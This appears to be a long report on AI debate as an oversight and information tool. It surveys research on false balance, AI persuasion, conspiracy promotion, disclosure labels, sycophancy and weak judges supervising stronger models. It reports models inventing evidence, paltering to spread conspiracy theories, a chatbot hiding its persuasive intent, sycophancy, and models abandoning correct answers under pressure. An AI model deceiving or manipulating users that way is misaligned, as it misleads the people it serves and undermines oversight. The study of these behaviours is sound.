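Polarisation would be most damaging if it made people cling to false beliefs. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire" effect in experiments with mock news articles. Correcting a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made some readers believe it more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran the same kind of experiment on 36 issues and found backfire on only one, according to Guess and Coppock, who cite an earlier version of the work Wood and Porter published in 2019. In a later book, Wood and Porter tested more than fifty corrections and, as Coppock notes, found no backfire.

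Guess and Coppock mention two exceptions, studies in which correcting a misperception about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate. They also caution that an average can hide some individuals who move the wrong way. Still, there is little evidence that a debate would routinely drive people deeper into error.

Messages about who supports a position are a bigger worry. Coppock excludes them from his claim because they can push people in opposite directions. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, for example, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less. An AI advocate should therefore avoid telling readers which party agrees with it. This is a problem for Carl Shulman's proposal that rival factions should each have their own AI advisers, because all the advice would come with a party label, at least whenever the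 advisers disagreed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, though, a warning about partisan bias weakened ChatGPT's effect but did not reverse it.

Biased assimilation is real even if polarisation is rare, and it may be less irrational than it looks. Coppock imagines a climate sceptic who reasons soundly from badly wrong beliefs: that only 5% of studies are good, that a good study would find climate change to be real 1% of the time, and that a bad one would do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, this sceptic should give a study that supports climate change a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that denies it a 51% chance.

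So readers of a debate can rate an advocate's case as poor and still move towards its conclusion. The rating matters a great deal in training, but less to the public. If a service asked its users which side had argued better, their answers would mostly reflect what they believed beforehand, and its operators might wrongly conclude that the debate had changed nobody's mind.

### How industries turned balance into doubt

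A company can defend a dangerous product by leaving the public in doubt about the danger, even if it convinces no one that the product is safe. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies responded in the 1950s to research linking smoking with cancer. The companies hired a public relations firm, funded their own research and pressed journalists to report both sides. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. The book also shows that a few scientists who had worked with the industry later disputed the evidence on global warming.

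The method worked because journalists already valued balance. In the early 2000s, most stories about climate change in leading American newspapers gave the two sides roughly equal attention. The *Consensus Handbook* (Cook, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) reports that people estimate on average that 67% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, when the true figure is 97%. Only 13% of Americans know that it is above 90%. These surveys cannot show that balanced reporting caused this underestimate, since many people hear about climate change mainly from politicians or friends.

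An advocate in the 2018 debate game gains nothing if the judge remains undecided, but a company that wants to delay regulation gains a great deal when people are undecided. A debate service that assigns an advocate to each side would give such a company a hearing on every question, without the campaigning that the tobacco industry had to do to get one.

### One expert against one

If 97 experts hold one view and 3 hold another, a news programme that interviews one expert from each side gives half of its interviews to a view held by 3% of the experts. Relative to the number of experts who hold it, the minority view gets about 32 times as much attention as the majority view.

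Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that experts are split 97 to 3 or 50 to 50. The programme always invites one guest from each side, so their disagreement is no evidence about the split, and the probability of a 97–3 split should stay at 50%. A viewer who reasoned as if the guests had been picked at random would lower it to about 10%, because two randomly chosen experts would disagree about 6% of the time with a 97–3 split and about 50% of the time with an even one.

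People seem to make this kind of mistake even when they know how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people tables of how many film critics liked a film, or how many economists agreed with a statement about policy. Some people saw only the table, while others also saw one real comment from each side and were told how Koehler had chosen the comments. Both groups then judged how far the experts agreed.

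The comments gave people no good reason to change their answers. Yet those who read them perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all economists agreed. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that these readers were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

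Koehler suggests several possible causes without testing them. People may find it hard to discount a comment for the way it was selected, as in the example of the two guests. Two opposed comments may also make people see the issue as having two halves, which draws their estimates towards the middle, or the conflict itself may make people feel unsure.

Koehler also reviews experiments by Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and their colleagues, who gave people newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Some articles reported only the scientific view, and others also included claims that the link exists. People who read both sides thought that experts were less certain and disagreed more.

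Koehler describes two other studies, which had mixed results. In one, a comment from a dissenting expert did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to people, but mentioning studies with opposite results did. In the other, reading conflicting articles made people more uncertain about one issue and less uncertain about another. So false balance does not always create doubt, but it did in Koehler's experiments, even when people were shown the true numbers.

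### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is to let both sides speak but tell the audience which side most experts support. Journalists call this "weight of evidence" reporting, and *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* says the BBC has adopted it. In a debate about whether vaccines cause autism, a service could state above the first turn that nearly all researchers who have studied the question think vaccines do not cause it.

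Koehler's experiments tested this remedy in about its clearest form, an exact count, and the count did not undo the effect of the two comments. However, every participant saw the count, so the experiments do not show how much worse people would have done with the comments alone. The remedy may well help a great deal and still leave people with too much doubt.

Explaining why the minority is wrong might help more than telling people how small it is. In the Cambridge study, a detailed warning about the climate petition preserved more than half of what people had gained from the consensus chart. Koehler's experts never answered each other, but in an AI debate the advocate for the majority view could explain what the three dissenters had got wrong. The Cambridge result gives some reason to expect this to work better than just giving the number of dissenters. Unlike in the Cambridge study, though,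 the dissenters' advocate would then reply.

Somebody also has to decide which side has more support. For climate change or vaccines, a service could rely on published reviews and surveys of experts, but for a new drug there may be no such survey. For the questions that led Irving and his colleagues to propose debate, where an AI system knows more than any person, there may be no human experts to survey. The statement therefore requires a trusted party that already knows roughly what the answer is, and debate was meant to work without one. A service that had such a party would have to explain why users should read the debate at all.

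The advocates could argue about the weight of evidence themselves. "97% of climate scientists agree" is a small factual claim that a reader can check, and debate should be good at settling such claims. An opponent could still cite a petition with thousands of signatures, and the reader would have to know why that is a worse guide than a survey of researchers. Arguing about the weight of evidence might work for a patient reader, but Koehler's participants still went wrong when they had the correct figure in front of them and nobody disputed it.

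### Doubt after an AI debate

AI could make false balance worse. A newspaper looking for a dissenter has to find a real one, who may be obviously unqualified. An AI system can write an equally polished case for either side, even for a position that no expert holds, so readers lose a possible clue about which side is weaker.

The 2018 design avoids part of the problem by letting both advocates choose the same answer. A user who asked whether smoking causes cancer would see the two systems agree, and disagreement on another question would be a sign that the question was harder. When a service assigns the sides, the systems disagree on every question, so readers can't use disagreement to judge which questions are harder.

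Some readers may give up on judging which side is right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that people who see AI systems contradict each other may come to distrust all of them, and then lose out to competitors who still take AI advice. It also describes a better outcome, in which people accept that AI systems will often disagree and create a procedure for reaching an answer anyway. Both outcomes are guesses about officials using future systems, with no data to support them. For an ordinary user, the closest equivalent to such a procedure may be asking a doctor or looking up a review, and a debate that prompted people to do this would have helped them somewhat.

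Becoming less confident is not a harm in itself. Koehler cites a 1996 study he co-wrote, in which people predicted outcomes from the arguments in legal cases. Seeing both sides could make them less confident than seeing one side, even when it made their predictions more accurate. A good debate probably ought to make someone who is sure about the effects of a universal basic income less sure, but it should not make people doubt that smoking causes cancer.

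A test of AI debate should therefore include both settled and unsettled questions, and measure whether readers can still tell them apart after the debate. Researchers should also ask readers how far they think experts agree. Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues, recorded what people themselves believed, but a reader can move towards the right answer about masks and still think that scientists are evenly split. That reader may be easier to talk out of the right answer later, and has less reason to support a policy based on it.

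## The argument for one accurate assistant instead of two advocates

Opponents of debate think that making an advocate defend a falsehood, which a service with assigned sides must often do, causes the harm that debate is meant to prevent. A user who asks whether vaccines cause autism would get a well-written case that they do, only because the format needs a second side. These critics would prefer one assistant that has no side to defend, gives the answer it has most reason to believe, and says how sure it is.

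Supporters of a single accurate assistant also object to debate for reasons beyond its effect on individual users. A debate service needs models that will argue for anything, which propagandists need too. A company can train a model to refuse to argue for falsehoods, but that model could not then serve as an advocate. Using one accurate assistant also avoids making false arguments that then need rebutting.

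Single assistants have a good record of correcting false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* extends the result to beliefs tied to prejudice. However, in an experiment described in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, ChatGPT made people less certain of most false or unsupported beliefs, but not of those about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

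The assistants in the conspiracy studies were also advocates, but the researchers had assigned them the accurate position. The obvious next step was to have them argue for false claims.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then discussed the theory with an AI model told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. The model was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

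| Experiment and model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model promoted the theories just as readily. Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more afterwards.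 A company that judged its assistant by users' ratings would not notice that it was misleading them.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two thirds. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations in which it should have promoted a theory, the model made little effort to do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model followed its instructions, it kept 64% of its earlier effect.

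GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved like this without an accuracy rule. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Fewer than 4% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. So a developer can build an assistant that is hard to use for promoting falsehoods, although three of the four developers had not done so.

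These results support using a single assistant only indirectly. None of the experiments included an assistant with no side to argue, which is what critics of debate recommend. GPT-5.2 came closest because it ignored its instructions. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against them was nearly always right. The results don't show how an assistant would do on a question that experts have not settled.

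After the conversations that promoted the belief, the researchers told people that the model might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the earlier false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. So an AI-induced belief is not hard to reverse, at least if the correction comes immediately. A critic of debate can say that a false argument does limited damage if something accurate follows it, and a supporter can answer that the correction came from a second AI.

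People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Conversations that argued against a theory cut the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while those that argued for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

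An accuracy rule helps only when the operator wants an accurate assistant. For other chatbots, regulators have mostly relied on labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label with 1,500 UK adults the week before the requirement took effect. Everyone talked to the same campaign chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label, another saw a card and a banner marked "AI-generated content", and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's goal and its actual instructions, including the one about hiding its goal.

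Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the disclosure of intent. The AI label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had never seen. People who had read the instructions found the chatbot more manipulative and reported arguing against it more in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they had not simply given up on the conversation.

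Adding a card takes almost no resources compared with running a second advocate, and this one halved the chatbot's effect. But readers can't tell which claims are false just from knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, so they may resist a good argument as much as a bad one. The experiment can't show whether participants did this, because it used policy questions with no agreed answer. Earlier participants had also been fairly easy to persuade on the 60 policies it used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the warning may weaken as people get used to it, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could misdescribe its own chatbot.

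People may need a prompt of this kind because they seldom argue with AI systems. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less and moved further towards its view. They seemed to think that arguing was pointless because the AI's position was fixed. When the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and its persuasive advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they could not answer.

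An opposing advocate would supply the objections that these people kept to themselves. A simpler option is to tell users that the assistant will change its answer if they give it a good reason. However, the ChatGPT experiment that Tech Policy Press describes casts doubt on the effect, because whether people thought they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson made no clear difference. That experiment was about factual beliefs, and people may have fewer arguments of their own about vaccine safety than about when they like to exercise.

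### Time, computing and what people want

Typical conversations lasted five to six minutes in the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues and nearly ten with the newer models, compared with about eleven for each claim in the COVID-19 debates. A thorough discussion with one assistant is not quick either. The gap is much wider for everyday questions, such as converting ounces to grams, which an assistant can answer in a sentence or two without a debate. A three-round debate also takes six AI replies instead of one, and a model must process everything that came before each new reply.

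The danger of AI persuasion may not yet be great enough to justify the burden of a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. The eight-week test of covert persuasion by Velez and his colleagues, which barely changed anyone's views, supports this argument. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so its apparent absence is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, but it is still a reason not to impose a debate on every user today.

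*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophantic models, which flatter users and tell them they are right. A single conversation with such a model left people surer of their own position in a personal conflict and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted and preferred these models. According to Stanford University (2026), models in the same research often affirmed what users had done even when it was harmful or illegal.

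If people like being agreed with, few will choose a service in which one advocate always disagrees with them. An accurate assistant has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because a debate at least gives every user an advocate who takes their side. The assistant must sometimes tell users only that they are wrong, and they may leave for a more agreeable competitor.

### Whether users can trust the one assistant

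Supporters of debate reply that an accuracy rule protects people only if the provider is honest and the model is right, and users can't check either. Costello and colleagues switched the same model from opposing conspiracy theories to promoting them by changing instructions that participants never saw. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model about equally unbiased whether it opposed or promoted the theories.

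Even an honest provider's model can lean in a direction that users do not notice. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as already existing, but only about 34% when the question described the same trade-off as a new proposal. A person who asks once has no reason to suspect that the other wording could have produced a different answer.

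Making every statement accurate would not be enough either. In each of the first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the conversations in which the model promoted a conspiracy theory, and picked out the quarter whose claims were most accurate. Belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The models were *paltering*, or using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot could say, truthfully, that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and leave out that nothing connects those experiments to the trails behind aircraft. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find nothing to correct, but an opponent can supply the missing fact. This is probably the best argument for a second advocate, and it comes from the accuracy experiment.

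Users cannot test an assistant by arguing with it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. MIT Sloan describes the opposite behaviour in a study at Boston Consulting Group, where a model defended its original answer harder the more the consultants challenged it. If models sometimes abandon correct answers and sometimes defend their answers harder, users can learn very little from how a model reacts to a challenge. People invited to change an assistant's mind might also succeed when they are wrong.

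This reply is weaker than it seems because, although users cannot audit a model, researchers can, by asking it questions they already know the answers to. That is how Costello and colleagues learned that GPT-5.2 was harder to misuse than its competitors. Debate also requires trusting a provider unless somebody independent supplies or checks the advocates, since a dishonest company could choose both advocates and write their instructions.

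### Products that show several models' answers

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched Model Council in February 2026. Castellano's *What is Model Council?* explains that it sends a question to three models at once. Another model then combines their replies into one answer that shows where they agree and differ. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, has a feature with the same name for customers in an early-access programme. It keeps the full reports by a GPT model and a Claude model and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what only one of them found.

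Neither product assigns its models a side, so agreement between the models is somewhat informative. In *Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland treats disagreement as a signal to slow down and check, and warns that models often make the same errors. Users of the Perplexity version must also trust the model that combines the answers.

There is little evidence that these products help anyone. Engelland cites research in which several models reasoned more accurately together than one did alone, but that research concerns the models' answers, not what readers go on to believe. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people make better decisions with either version of Model Council, or figures on how often they use it. Perplexity's pricing suggests that it does not see the feature as a default for the public. Tomsic, in *Perplexity Just Automated Model Testing*, says the plan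 that includes it costs $200 a month. *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* recommends the feature for things like major purchases and career moves.

### Between one answer and a full debate

An assistant could answer as usual, and the user could press a button to request a critique. The critic, an AI that is free to agree with the answer, would give the most serious objection it could find. One critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate with much less reading. *A proposal for a low-salience Flip it indicator to reintroduce intellectual exercise*, a speculative forum post, describes an icon that becomes more visible when the model has a plausible alternative to offer. Each objection would come with a note on how well the evidence supports it, to avoid false balance. The post concedes that people who already like to question their own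 views would benefit most.

Another possibility is to hold debates only where a mistake would be serious, for example over a medical treatment. If a debate takes ten times as much computing as an ordinary answer, adding one for 2% of questions raises total computing by only 20%. Choosing those questions is harder, because users who are confident and wrong will not ask for a debate, and if the provider chooses, it also decides which of its own answers people see challenged. Disagreement between models could trigger a debate, but then every question would need several answers, and a mistake that all the models made would never be debated.

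Users could also get a second opinion from another provider. The best evidence that this would help comes from the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave every correction, whichever model had done the persuading. GPT-4o reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory, even though it was older than all four models that had made them. It also talked to people whom a model had argued out of a conspiracy theory, and they kept their new view. An advocate told to oppose whatever the first model had argued would have attacked the accurate arguments as well as the false ones.

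GPT-4o had advantages that an ordinary second opinion would lack. It could read the whole conversation and the first model's hidden instructions, and the first model could not reply. People the first model had tried to mislead also read a warning before the correction began. If a second opinion lacks these advantages and conflicts with the first, users may just trust both less. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a related effect in mock mental health consultations, where an AI second opinion affected how credible people found the doctor. That effect is useful if the doctor is wrong but harmful otherwise.

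An accuracy rule could also apply to both advocates in a debate. Under such a rule, GPT-4o moved people 11.0 points away from a conspiracy theory but only 4.6 points towards one, so the advocate for the truth might start with an advantage that it otherwise lacks. The other advocate might not argue its assigned side at all in perhaps one debate in seven, judging by how often GPT-4o failed to promote the theory. A service would then have to decide whether to require it to argue that side, as Carro and colleagues did with their rule about consistent positions, or let the user see that it could not argue that side accurately.

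## Do non-experts find the right answer more often with two advocates?

Even if both advocates make only accurate claims, a debate service is worth having only if people reach the truth more often by hearing two of them. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions in which the judge has no stake, such as why a character in a science-fiction story did something. Judges have no strong opinions about such questions beforehand, so these experiments leave out the effect of existing beliefs.

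### When the judge can look at the story

The first large test used human writers and human judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. The writers argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, using up to 500 characters and three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments.

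About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with the arguments as well. On the other questions too, the quotations helped people and the arguments added nothing. Workers also leaned slightly towards whichever answer had the longer argument, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

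These arguments did not respond to each other, which might have explained the result, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Poor writing is unlikely to explain the result, because two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10.

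In both studies, the judges could search the story themselves and use a good quotation to find the relevant passage, so arguments could add little.

### When only the advocates can read it

Later experiments created an information gap by letting the advocates, but not the judge, read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability after each round, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The lone debater in a consultancy had twice as much space.

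With human debaters, the human judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also unconvincing when it argued for false answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the false answer (87%) than when it argued for the true one (74%), whereas they were wrong 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for the false answer.

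The judges' mistakes suggest how an opponent helps. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. In the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed useful evidence 46% of the time, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument 38% of the time. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other. These judges were competing for places on a leaderboard, so ordinary users would probably stop early more often.

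Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that judges found the right answer more often with two AI advocates than with one, a result GPT-4 had not produced. In a similar task, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and software checked their quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The corresponding figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that models had become good enough at debating for results to start appearing.

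People who have read the stories score about 89% on a similar set of questions, so the human judges came close to the likely maximum. They also had a fair idea of when they were right. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% sure, they were right 94% of the time. But they were much better prepared than casual readers. The researchers trained 30 people, kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best, and had them practise for five weeks. Confidence was also a much worse guide in the manipulated debates of Liu and colleagues, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

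The researchers made the advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This raised AI judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. The more persuasive advocates used longer genuine quotations, and more of them, which favours whoever has the better evidence. Experiments that train advocates to win have had more mixed results.

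The quotations mattered more than the prose around them. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotations, because a dishonest advocate could then make up a different story. With only the quotations, the judges were much more accurate than with quotations and prose together. Parrish and her colleagues had found a weaker version of this effect with human judges. Much of debate's benefit in these experiments may therefore come from having two opposed parties search for evidence. If so, a service could show the strongest quotation that each side can find and keep the argument very short.

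### When the judge lacks skill, not information

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial way to make someone a non-expert. A user who asks about masks can open the same studies as the AI system but may not know how to read them. This capability gap between advocates and judge is closer to what a public service would face.

In 2024, a team at New York University tried to test debate across such a gap with human judges. The judges, who could not program, saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the code would produce. Either two AI systems argued for different outputs (a debate), or one argued for an output chosen at random (a consultancy). The judges could search the web. The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project.

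The AI systems in the coding experiment were bad at lying. On easy questions they could not build a competent case for the wrong output. One consultant, pressed for evidence, said its answer followed from the code's "abstract" logic. On harder questions even the honest advocates made too many mistakes, and one dishonest consultant asserted that 14 is less than 5. Judges caught lone liars so easily that an opponent could add little. The team did not regard this as evidence against debate, because the systems did not lie well enough to pose the danger it wanted to study. Today's models lie much better, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed, so the coding experiment would be worth repeating.

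So far, almost all the evidence on capability gaps comes from AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine sets, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Four AI models judged the debates, three of them weaker than the advocates. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. Beating the judge model's unaided answers was a harder test.

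When the advocates could read an article that the judge could not, debate passed this test for every judge except the weakest, but judges did even better when they read the article themselves. When judges and advocates had the same information, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate on the text questions, and an older Gemini model showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. One round of debate worked as well as three. Kenton and colleagues suspect that tests with AI judges understate how much debate helps, because developers train models to answer questions directly rather than weigh two cases. That is plausible, since Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people but mostly did not help weaker models.

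### An answer and one critique

A newer experiment helps explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did away with assigned sides. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then assessed the solution and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker AI judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct. The experiment compared this setup with *open consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for the answer it has chosen.

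Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Advocate and critic | AI judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
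| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No clear gain |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No clear gain |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was no better, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for success.

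The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the judges' reasoning and counted how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. In the successful pairings, it nearly always did. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. It summarised the critique as a second opinion instead of testing its claims. A person could easily do the same, particularly when the critique contains nothing they can check.

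Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and did not reduce their overall accuracy. A second independent consultant, using as much computing as the critic, did not close the gap on programming problems. These results support offering an ordinary answer with one critique on request, at least where the critic can point to something definite, such as an input that makes a program fail.

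There were only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so nobody can yet say which matters more. In an earlier study, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 experimental conditions, because AI judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both participants were wrong. The June 2026 version of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics problems and describes the pattern more simply, as a minimum level of ability the judge must have.

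### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Most of these experiments compare debate with a consultant who has to argue for the false answer half the time. A judge who believes whatever a single AI tells them will be right 50% of the time with that consultant, and 90% of the time with an ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time, even though their judgement is the same in both cases. A debate that leaves people right 84% of the time is therefore much better than the consultant but worse than the assistant.

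Real people are not quite so trusting, but they come close on unfamiliar questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI arguments for false answers persuaded unsure people as well as arguments for true ones did. Arguments for false answers were relatively less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth, and people probably consult an assistant mostly when they are unsure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. How well it serves them depends heavily on how often that model is right.

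Michael and colleagues had good reasons for their design, but those reasons concern the training of future models. They wanted to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right and its graders cannot tell when it is wrong. An even split also stops judges from scoring well just by trusting the expert, and it produces enough false arguments to study. Kenton and colleagues themselves call the consultant "a weak baseline" because of the even split.

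Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Their consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. AI judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. To compare this with debate, the researchers noted which advocate in each debate was defending the answer the model would have chosen. AI judges rejected far more of the model's wrong choices after a debate than after open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the reading questions, where debate had looked strongest, judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy. On the other questions, the best judge was about as accurate with either method, and weaker judges were less accurate after debate.

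A rough calculation gives a similar result for people. In the New York University experiment, human judges were right 60% of the time when the human consultant was lying. If half the consultants were lying, the overall figure of 74% means judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. With a consultant who was honest nine times in ten, judges would have been right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), slightly more than the 84% they achieved with debates. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were honest about 86% of the time. This assumes judges would be just as suspicious of a reliable consultant. If they believed everything they were told by the consultant who was honest nine times in ten, they would be right 90% of the time.

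*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication by Fleming, provides data for the same calculation with an AI judge. GPT-4 Turbo answered 40 questions about stories it could not read. It was right 16 times alone, 33 times after a debate, 39 times with an honest consultant and 13 times with a dishonest one. On these figures, the judge would do better with a consultant than with a debate if the consultant was right more than about 77% of the time. With so few questions, the true threshold could be quite different.

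### People with an ordinary assistant

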